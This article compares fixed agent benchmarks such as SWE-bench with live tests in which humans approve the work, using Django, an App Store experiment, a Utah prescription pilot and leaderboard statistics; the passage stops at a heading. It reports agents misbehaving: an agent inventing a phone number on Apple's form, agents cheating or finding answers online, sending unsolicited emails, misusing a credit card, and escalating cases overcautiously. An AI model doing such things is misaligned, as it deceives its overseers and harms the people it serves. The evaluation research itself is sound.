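# Testing AI agents on real work with human approval, compared with benchmarks

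## The two kinds of test and how they differ

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. There are two main ways to test one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run the same way for every agent. In a live approval test, the agent does work that someone needs, and the result takes effect only if a human reviewer accepts it. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from software, because researchers have used both methods there on similar work.

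### One bug, handled twice

Django, a free framework for building websites in Python, checks that usernames contain only letters, digits and a few symbols. For years it did this with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with an invisible newline at the end. Grosse reported the fault in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, because `\Z` matches only at the true end.

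That bug is now a task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from old pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers accept ("merge") or reject. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

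The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from before the fix. For the username bug, these are Grosse's report and a copy of Django that still contains the faulty pattern. The agent can edit the files in any way. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the testers withhold the human-written fix and the tests that came with it.

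An automatic grader, a program that scores the agent's result, then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the issue. In this example, those tests check that Django rejects a username with a newline at the end. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, and is there to catch patches that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

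Many published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset that includes the username bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened the original tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks they examined, and 500 of the rest became the new benchmark.

The people who fixed the bug followed a different process. Someone on the project marked Grosse's report as accepted, and a contributor opened a pull request. A reviewer named Tim pointed out that the new tests did not cover a newline at the *start* of a username, and the ticket was sent back because the patch needed improvement. The contributor then checked how Django compiles the pattern, found that the original `^` at the start already rejected a leading newline, and restored it, so the only remaining change was the `\Z` at the end. The project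 closed the ticket as fixed, and Django's released source code contains the corrected pattern.

In a live approval test, the agent takes the contributor's place on an issue that is still open and follows the project's usual procedure. GitHub hosts many such projects, and its guide *Pull request reviews* lists three options for a reviewer: comment, approve, or request changes. Reviewers can attach comments to particular lines and suggest exact replacements, and a project's administrators can require an approval before anyone merges. The agent answers the comments and revises its patch, perhaps several times. Finally, a maintainer, a person who decides what goes into the project, merges or rejects the pull request.

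If an agent had copied Grosse's suggestion exactly, including the `\A`, its patch would have produced the same hidden test results as the official one, since the two patterns behave identically in this setting. A maintainer might have merged it too, or might have questioned the unnecessary change to the opening marker.

### Three things change at once

Benchmarks and live tests differ in where the tasks come from, whether the results take effect in the world, and who or what judges them. These are separate choices that are easy to confuse.

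SWE-bench tasks are problems that people have already solved, and the solutions are public. This creates a risk of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The username bug is an example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, when given the task's identifier and asked for the text and the fix, produced the corrected pattern and the right line numbers. A newly opened issue has no published fix that a model could have seen in training. Nobody has screened it either, so it may be vague, a duplicate, or a request that the maintainers don't want anyone to carry out, whereas every SWE-bench task has at least one known solution and a test that accepts it.

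The two kinds of test also differ in whether the agent's work takes effect. Testers can discard a patch after a benchmark run, so a bad one harms nobody. In a test on real work, a merged change to Django's username check alters which names real websites accept, so a bad change can do damage. The maintainer who approves it has to live with the result, which gives them a reason to look closely that a paid grader of discarded work may lack.

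A program that judges an agent's work applies the same rule every time, but it checks only what someone wrote into its tests. A maintainer can consider whether the code is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether the change was a good idea, though two maintainers can disagree about all of this. Tests with a human judge usually also let the agent revise its work, but not always. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers wrote feedback on agents' patches, but the agents had no chance to respond to it.

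That study, by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also shows why the three choices should be considered separately. Maintainers reviewed patches for old SWE-bench issues in private copies of their projects and said whether they would hypothetically merge them. The tasks were unchanged and no patch took effect, so any difference between the test results and the maintainers' decisions comes mainly from who or what judged the work. If an agent instead scores 80% on SWE-bench and maintainers merge half of its live pull requests, the drop could come from any of the three choices, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

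The table places five designs on these dimensions. GDPval is a set of office tasks. According to OpenAI, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. The app is the one an agent built and submitted to Apple's App Store in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). In a randomised comparison, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two agents and compares the results.

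| Design | Where the tasks come from | Does the result take effect? | Who or what judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Old issues that people have already fixed | No | Hidden tests |
| GDPval | Experts write them for the test | No | Expert reviewers |
| Maintainers reviewing old patches | Old issues from SWE-bench Verified | No, the decisions are hypothetical | Maintainers |
| App submitted to Apple | Researchers set one task | Yes, the app goes on sale or on free offer | Apple's reviewers |
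| Randomised comparison inside a product | Users' own requests | Yes | Users, through what they keep, discard or rate |

Only some combinations are common, but a test can match a live approval test on some rows and not on others. Nobody in particular needed the app that was submitted to Apple, so by a strict reading that test falls short on the source of its task, although it did produce a real app in the store. The randomised comparison has real requests and real effects but often no formal approval, because a user can judge the agent's paragraph simply by deleting it.

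### Terms for reading the results

The approval rate is the share of an agent's submitted results that reviewers accept. If an agent opens 50 pull requests and maintainers merge 30, its approval rate is 60%. Calculating the rate requires rules, such as how to treat unreviewed pull requests and whether a patch counts as a success if a maintainer half rewrote it before merging.

Both people and programs can approve bad work or reject good work when they judge it. The first error is a false approval. Apple's reviewers approved the agent's app even though its sound switch did nothing, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Programs make the same mistake when their tests check too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and found tasks on which incomplete fixes could pass.

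A false rejection happens when good work is rejected. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the repaired function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The agent isn't shown that discussion, so almost any sensible repair fails.

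Neither kind of error shows up in the score. To identify a merge as a false approval, someone needs other evidence that the code was bad, for example that it broke something a month later.

Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability people take it to measure. According to estimates by the people who screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which Brand and Denain analyse, an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. A high score is therefore decent evidence that an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can do a software engineer's job. Live tests have this problem too, because an approval rate reflects how hard the issues were and how patient the maintainers were that week, as well as the quality of the agent's code.

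### A gradient of five levels

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluation methods on a different scheme, a gradient from cheap and automatic to slow and laborious. They argue that the laborious end becomes necessary as agents improve and come close to full marks on simpler tests. The gradient has five levels:

1. Single questions with short answers, such as the multiple-choice exams MMLU and GPQA.
2. Open-ended chat, as in WildBench, which uses requests from real users.
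3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome. SWE-bench belongs here.
4. Agent benchmarks in which researchers also read the logs, the record of what the agent did at each step.
5. Open-world evaluations: one long, messy task or a handful of them, usually in a real setting, which researchers assess mainly by studying the agent's behaviour in detail.

In an essay version under the same title, Kapoor and colleagues describe the trade-offs at each level. Multiple-choice exams are useful for testing broad knowledge, but their construct validity is low because people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Outcome-only benchmarks use real tasks but don't assess how the agent approached them. Reading the logs exposes errors and cheating, but the tasks are still predefined and the environment is still sealed off. Open-world evaluations can show the most an agent can do, but their results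 are hard to reproduce or compare.

The researchers consider five features together when deciding whether a test counts as open-world: whether it takes place in a live setting, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may step in when the agent hits an incidental obstacle, and whether the assessment is based on the logs or on an average score. They count an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler as open-world, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one very long task with a qualitative assessment. They note that GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work, but works much more like an outcome-only benchmark when a language model grades it.

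The gradient and the three dimensions therefore do not match. For example, maintainers in a live test might rule on 500 small pull requests, with the researchers reporting only the approval rate. That test has real tasks, real effects and human judges, but it looks like level three on most of the five features. The gradient is useful for judging how much effort a test takes and how much detail it yields, but it is a poor guide to whether anybody accepted the work.

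### What people decide with the results

Buyers ask the narrowest question, which is how much of their own firm's work an agent would do acceptably and how much staff time it would take to check. A trial on the firm's own backlog comes closest to answering that. Benchmark scores help mostly with choosing a shortlist, since every candidate attempts the same tasks.

Developers use test results to help decide whether to release a model. OpenAI reports a range of benchmarks with each release and says the results inform its decisions on deployment and safety. It had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

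Forecasters want to measure a trend, which requires a test that stays the same from year to year, and live tasks keep changing. But they also want to know what the trend means outside the test, and METR advises them to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence rather than as decisive. Kapoor and colleagues think open-world evaluations can help by giving early warning, because something an agent can do once, at great expense and with some help, may soon be cheap and common.

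For a buyer, wrongly approving bad code is usually worse than wrongly rejecting good code, because the firm ends up running it. When a test checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, wrongly rejecting good code is worse, because it can make a capable model look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes assessments that check for certain capabilities named in advance, with further decisions depending on the result. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far a model could act on its own, and it built the Verified subset because the original made models look less able than they were.

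## The case for real work and live approval

Before a program can score a task, someone has to state the task exactly and write a check that returns pass or fail. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task specified precisely enough to score this way can also be trained for. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. Like a benchmark, this requires a task, an environment to work in and an automatic grader. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, also supports this kind of training.

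Keeping some benchmark tasks secret is of limited help, because developers can train on the public tasks, which are much like the hidden ones. The score can then rise without the agent getting better at other kinds of work. Training for a higher score can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that guesses when it is unsure will get more multiple-choice medical questions right, but a doctor who relies on it for real decisions will be worse off.

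Developers can train agents on reviewers' decisions as well as on benchmarks. But those decisions arrive slowly and cost a lot, so there are far fewer of them to train on.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers also remove much of what makes work difficult, such as unclear requests, accounts, forms, waiting and other people. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave agents three pieces of his own work, including moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website. Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed such experiments, report that the agents partly succeeded but failed at basic operations in graphical interfaces and made up data. The tasks they could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when they worked from what was on the screen than when they worked in text.

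Negotiation is also hard to put in a benchmark, because designers can simulate only the kinds of customers they think of. The AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop with real customers and money. Kapoor and colleagues recount that staff at the *Wall Street Journal* tried to manipulate the agent and talked it into giving everything away.

Reviewers also apply standards that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. It passed 99% of a demanding test suite and could compile the Linux kernel, but users then complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the first program most beginners write, without extra setup. The programs it produced were also less efficient than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Someone deciding whether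 to adopt a compiler would care about both faults, and about whether anyone could maintain its code, even without a list of requirements.

### How benchmarks understate ability

A benchmark score can also be too low. An agent may be able to do a task but get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), a limit on how many requests it can send, or a button that doesn't respond. An automatic grader counts these as failures. A person watching a single long run can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue. This is impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks that testers rerun for every new model.

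Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. The C compiler cost about $20,000 in model fees. A benchmark of 300 tasks at that price would cost $6 million per run, so designers keep tasks short and budgets low. This is reasonable for measuring average performance, but Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of new abilities, so they are mainly interested in the best an agent can do with a large budget and some help.

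This part of the argument supports giving agents large budgets and human help more than it supports testing them on real work. Real websites also have CAPTCHAs, and an agent without human help would get stuck on them in a live test just as it does in a benchmark. The sandboxed C compiler experiment had a large budget even though nobody needed the compiler.

Some benchmark faults raise an agent's score and others lower it, and the two don't reliably cancel out. An agent that scores 60% may have passed some tasks because it had practised near-copies of them and failed others because a web page didn't load, and the score doesn't show how many of each there were. Designers can find such faults by reading the logs, but if they repair the benchmark, they have to rerun older models or lose the comparison over time. Many faults also go unnoticed until a stronger model is tested.

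Kapoor and colleagues want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them. They think benchmarks remain useful for measuring cost and reliability even when models score close to full marks. It is hard to find anyone respected in the field who would give up benchmarks.

### An agent publishes an app

The same researchers run a project called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. In its first experiment, they told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because other tests already cover coding and they were more interested in the paperwork. The agent had to obtain the certificates Apple requires, prepare screenshots and a store description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete compliance questionnaires and respond to anything Apple's reviewers asked. The agent succeeded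 if the app was published. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in.

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac with administrator rights, and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers did two dry runs, stopping both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue. During the real run they logged every action and checked on progress once a day.

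The testers told the agent that this was an evaluation. Models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and an agent that gets an app published has shown it can, whether or not it knew about the test. The testers also said that avoidable requests for help would count against the agent, but that it could freely hand over things like CAPTCHAs.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

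People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to their own setup:

- Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive windows, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to deal with them.
- The agent needed someone to log in to the Apple developer account.
- OpenClaw crashed once and someone had to restart it.
- The researchers gave the final approval for release, to comply with Apple's policy.

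The fifth was the agent's fault. It asked for help because it couldn't find the login details for the Apple account, which it already had. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory, found a stored access key, and used it to keep monitoring the app without logging in. The researchers regard this as a memory failure, since the agent could clearly use the credentials once it found them. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgment call.

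The researchers did not intervene in a second error because they noticed it only later, when they reviewed the logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. They suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that unnecessary questions would count against it. A test that recorded only whether Apple approved the app would have missed this error.

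The run cost about $1,000, including $25 for development and submission. Almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to subagents and keep shorter memory files, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

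The published app works, apart from the sound switch, but its store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved it without objection, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues call platform acceptance "a coarse signal of artifact quality".

### What one success supports

The run is good evidence that this agent could take a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. One example is enough, because the claim is only that this is possible. The run also supports the researchers' warning about spam. Someone flooding the store would pay for the setup once and then about $25 per app, plus whatever they chose to spend on checking for replies. The researchers told Apple's product security team four weeks before they published.

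A single success is very weak evidence about how often the agent would succeed. If its true chance of success is *p*, the chance of one success in one attempt is also *p*, so by the usual 5% standard a single success rules out only values of *p* below 5%. Ruling out all values below 90% would take 29 successes in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047. That would cost about $29,000 at the price of this run, and Apple would have to review 29 more apps.

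People can't use the result of a single run to rank models, because if a different agent had failed on its one attempt, the difference could easily be luck. The run also doesn't show that agents can build complicated apps.

### The authors' limits and recommendations

Repeating the test doesn't remove several of the limits that Kapoor and colleagues list. Results are hard to reproduce and compare, and they can go out of date because the setting changes. An agent with internet access may solve a problem because someone has posted the answer, and more answers will be online next year. Judging the result takes a lot of experts' time. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so even careful analysis may miss something important.

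Human help also makes it unclear who deserves credit for a success. In one experiment in their survey, researchers asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed alone, producing solutions that cheated, but one succeeded with human guidance. Whether that success shows what the agent can do depends on how much of the solution came from people, which readers can judge only if the researchers recorded it.

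Their six recommendations address some of these problems:

1. State which ability the test measures and what would follow from a success. People argued about the C compiler partly because some took it as a test of whether agents can work productively for weeks, and others as a test of whether they can make a usable compiler.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they did so.
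3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, for instance with a second agent that flags odd behaviour. In another long-running experiment, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the setup before they affect the result.
6. Report the cost along with the result. Where possible, also report the success rate for a given budget, or how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

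Publishing the logs lets other people check the analysis, but they can't repeat the run. The researchers published their logs. They say that almost every earlier experiment they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside ability.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah involves many more cases, and reviewers' decisions are meant to determine how much its AI system may do alone. Utah began the pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, a medical chatbot company whose system handles requests to renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal or passes the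 case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not renew controlled substances or start or change a treatment.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, although patients keep their right to sue. Physicians review every case at first and gradually fewer after that. The agreement measures performance partly by how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no minimum rate. Utah has since added a pilot for psychiatric medicines with a second company, Legion Health, which does include thresholds that the system must meet, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

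| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Physician reviews each renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

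Only the first stage tests live approval. In the second, a patient may already be taking the medicine when a physician reviews the renewal. The first stage is also too small to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If the system makes a harmful error once in 1,000 renewals, the first 250 have about a 22% chance of including one, and the first 1,250 have about a 71% chance.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

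The 91% is the better figure. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the two pilots measure agreement in the same way, neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has started an independent review.

In its application to the state, Doctronic cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Agreement was lower on live renewals. This difference shows why Utah had reason to want evidence from the actual job. But because the tasks were different, it isn't clear evidence that the offline test overstated the system's ability.

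Physicians also judged 31% of the escalations the system made on clinical grounds to be "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it could also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped. The agreement rates from the first months would then describe an older version of the system.

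About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

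In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement was "a controlled test" and pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

The second stage may involve less checking than the parties agreed to. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases, whereas under the signed agreement physicians review every case for the next 1,000 patients. With one renewal per patient, sampling would cut the number of reviews from 1,000 to 100, and the chance of catching an error that occurs on average once in 1,000 renewals from about 63% to about 10%.

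## The case for standardised benchmarks

Anyone who has a benchmark's tasks and grader can run a second agent on the same test, or rerun the first agent to check its published score. Nobody can repeat Utah's first 250 prescription renewals with a different system, because the patients already have their medicine and the physicians have already seen the cases. When a test can't be repeated, outsiders have to rely on the tester's report of the result.

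Benchmark runs are also cheap. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of testing one agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at $163 in model fees. No maintainer has to read the patches. A developer can afford to test every new version of an agent this way, and many outsiders who want to check the developer's figures can afford it too.

Testers can also decide how often rare or dangerous situations come up in a benchmark. As the Utah figures showed, a live pilot can easily miss a problem that occurs once in 1,000 renewals. Benchmark designers can write 250 cases with a dangerous combination of medicines and run them all in an afternoon, without harming a patient. Developers can do this before they release a model, when live testing would mean giving real people's work to a system whose faults are still unknown.

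### Shared tasks and progress in machine learning

Some supporters go further and claim that shared tasks are a main reason machine learning has advanced so quickly. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho credits three practices that matured during the 2010s: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a fixed numerical measure of success, competitors and a public leaderboard.

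When one team improves the best score, another can download its code, reproduce the result within minutes, change something and see whether the score goes up. Competing on a score also gives people a reason to reproduce each other's work, which they otherwise seldom have. Donoho thinks this loop matters more than any particular invention. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded challenges in speech and face recognition from the 1980s onwards, and performance kept improving under several different technologies. He argues that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, some other method would have improved in much the same way.

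This argument relies on history, and other things changed over the same period. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived. The fields that took up challenges may also have been those where success was easy to measure, which would have made progress easier anyway.

The argument applies only partly to agents. Donoho says all three practices are necessary and describes what happens when competitors keep their methods private, as in Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting which films its users would like. Everyone learns who won, but nobody can build on the winning method or check whether it won by luck. Most leading agents present the same problem, because the models inside them are proprietary even when the tasks are public. Competition has also become less standardised. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady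 Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how developers now announce results mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight a selection of benchmarks. If two companies choose different benchmarks, their models have no common task.

Live work meets Donoho's conditions even less well, since a fixed bug can't be reused as a challenge the next month. But his argument is about what helps researchers improve their systems, not what helps a buyer choose one.

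### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore use the same scaffold for each, but until recently they rarely did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked up earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold. Sayash Kapoor is also the first author of the argument for open-world evaluations.

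His team built a common harness, the software that hands out tasks, runs the agents and records the results. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. This took 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. The harness spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

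Several results would have been hard to see without common conditions:

- Setting a model to reason for longer failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.
- On a web navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, with a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Claude models did better with one of the two scaffolds and OpenAI's models with the other.
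- A scaffold built for repairing software beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
- The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues then used a language model to search the logs for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had found the answers online, which inflated their scores. Others had used the wrong credit card to book a flight in a simulation. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number, so customers can't use the score alone to tell these failures apart, though the difference would matter to them.

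The logs also showed faults in the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, although it might have failed some of those tasks anyway. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included worked examples that its makers had taken from the test. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

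### Do rankings hold up?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that the order in which they rank models tends to hold up elsewhere, even though the scores don't. In his essay "The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks", which shares its title with his 2025 book, he agrees with critics that benchmarks are gamed, are narrow and transfer poorly to the real world.

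His evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally also did better on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but accuracy did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

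Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice before testing it, but outsiders often can't do that with proprietary models. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

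With agents, the scaffold is a further complication. Ndzomga used a subset of the tasks in eight benchmarks to predict how agents would do on the full benchmarks. When the agents used a scaffold that was absent from the earlier data, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% in the easiest setting. They still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. This supports Hardt's pattern, but it is a much easier test than ImageNot, because each subset came from the same benchmark whose ranking was being predicted.

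A harder test comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed 22 benchmarks, nine of them from an expanded version of Kapoor's leaderboard. They calculated a reliability coefficient:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

Signal is the variance between agents that would persist under new conditions, and noise is the variance that could reorder them. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would repeat perfectly. For complete systems (a given model in a given scaffold), reliability on new tasks of the same kind was between 0.94 and 0.99. For models considered apart from their scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

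Adding tasks averages out luck with particular tasks, but it doesn't correct for a model that happens to suit the chosen scaffold. Even an infinite number of tasks would therefore raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. In a small example from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. In *SafetyRepro* (2026), changing only the test settings produced all six possible rankings of three small models on a safety benchmark.

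So Hardt's argument holds fairly well for complete agents, which are what buyers get, and poorly for the models inside them. It is still unclear whether the rankings stay the same on real work. *RehearsalBench* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison, although its models made forecasts rather than acting as agents. It ranked 12 models by how well they predicted the effects of changes at companies, first on the benchmark and then on changes that companies had really made. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. But the 95% interval ran down to 0.50, and leaving out two changes at American banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

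### Why the same tasks give more precise comparisons

Suppose one agent truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and another on 65%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when the agents are equally good (the 5% level). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks, which for one attempt per task comes to:

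n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to count as significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of results to reach that threshold. They add up to 2.8, which squared is 7.84, and the gap squared is 0.05² = 0.0025.

If each agent gets its own tasks, the variances of the two agents' results add up. A result of either 1 or 0 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so the total is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 tasks per agent.

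If both agents attempt the same tasks, the tester can subtract one result from the other on each task. The difference is 0 whenever both succeed or both fail. Suppose the better agent alone succeeds on 10% of tasks and the worse one alone on 5%. The average difference is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the average squared difference is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The formula now gives 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 tasks. Using the same tasks reduces the number needed because a hard task lowers both agents' chances of success, and subtraction removes that shared effect.

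A disagreement rate of 15% is optimistic for two unrelated agents. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the variance of the per-task difference in their scores was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tasks solved. If both agents solve 60% of tasks, the variance is 0.24, so they disagree on about 24% of tasks.

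| Comparison of 60% with 65% | Variance | Tasks | Attempts in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tasks for each agent | 0.4675 | 1,470 per agent | 2,940 |
| Same tasks, 24% disagreement | 0.24 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Same tasks, 15% disagreement | 0.1475 | 460 | 920 |

By this calculation, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, can reliably separate typical agents only if their scores differ by at least about six points. These figures also assume that the tasks are independent, but SWE-bench took its tasks from 12 projects, and an agent that handles one Django bug well will probably handle others well too. Miller gives the example of a reading test in which many questions share a passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

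Testers can also run the same agent on the same task several times and average the results. Wang found that random variation between attempts at the same task usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of tasks does. In one comparison of two models in training, the gap was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, which is too small to be significant. Averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

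Live work usually rules out both methods. Once Django's maintainers have merged a fix for the username bug, a second agent has nothing left to repair. A project could let two agents work on separate copies, but the maintainer would have to review twice as many patches, would already know the problem when reviewing the second, and could merge only one of them. So each task normally goes to one agent, ideally chosen at random. With 250 tasks per agent, such a test could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points.

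The advantage matters most where tasks or reviewers are scarce. It matters less to a company whose product handles thousands of requests a day, which can give each agent 1,470 of them in less than a day.

### Building and maintaining benchmarks in late 2026

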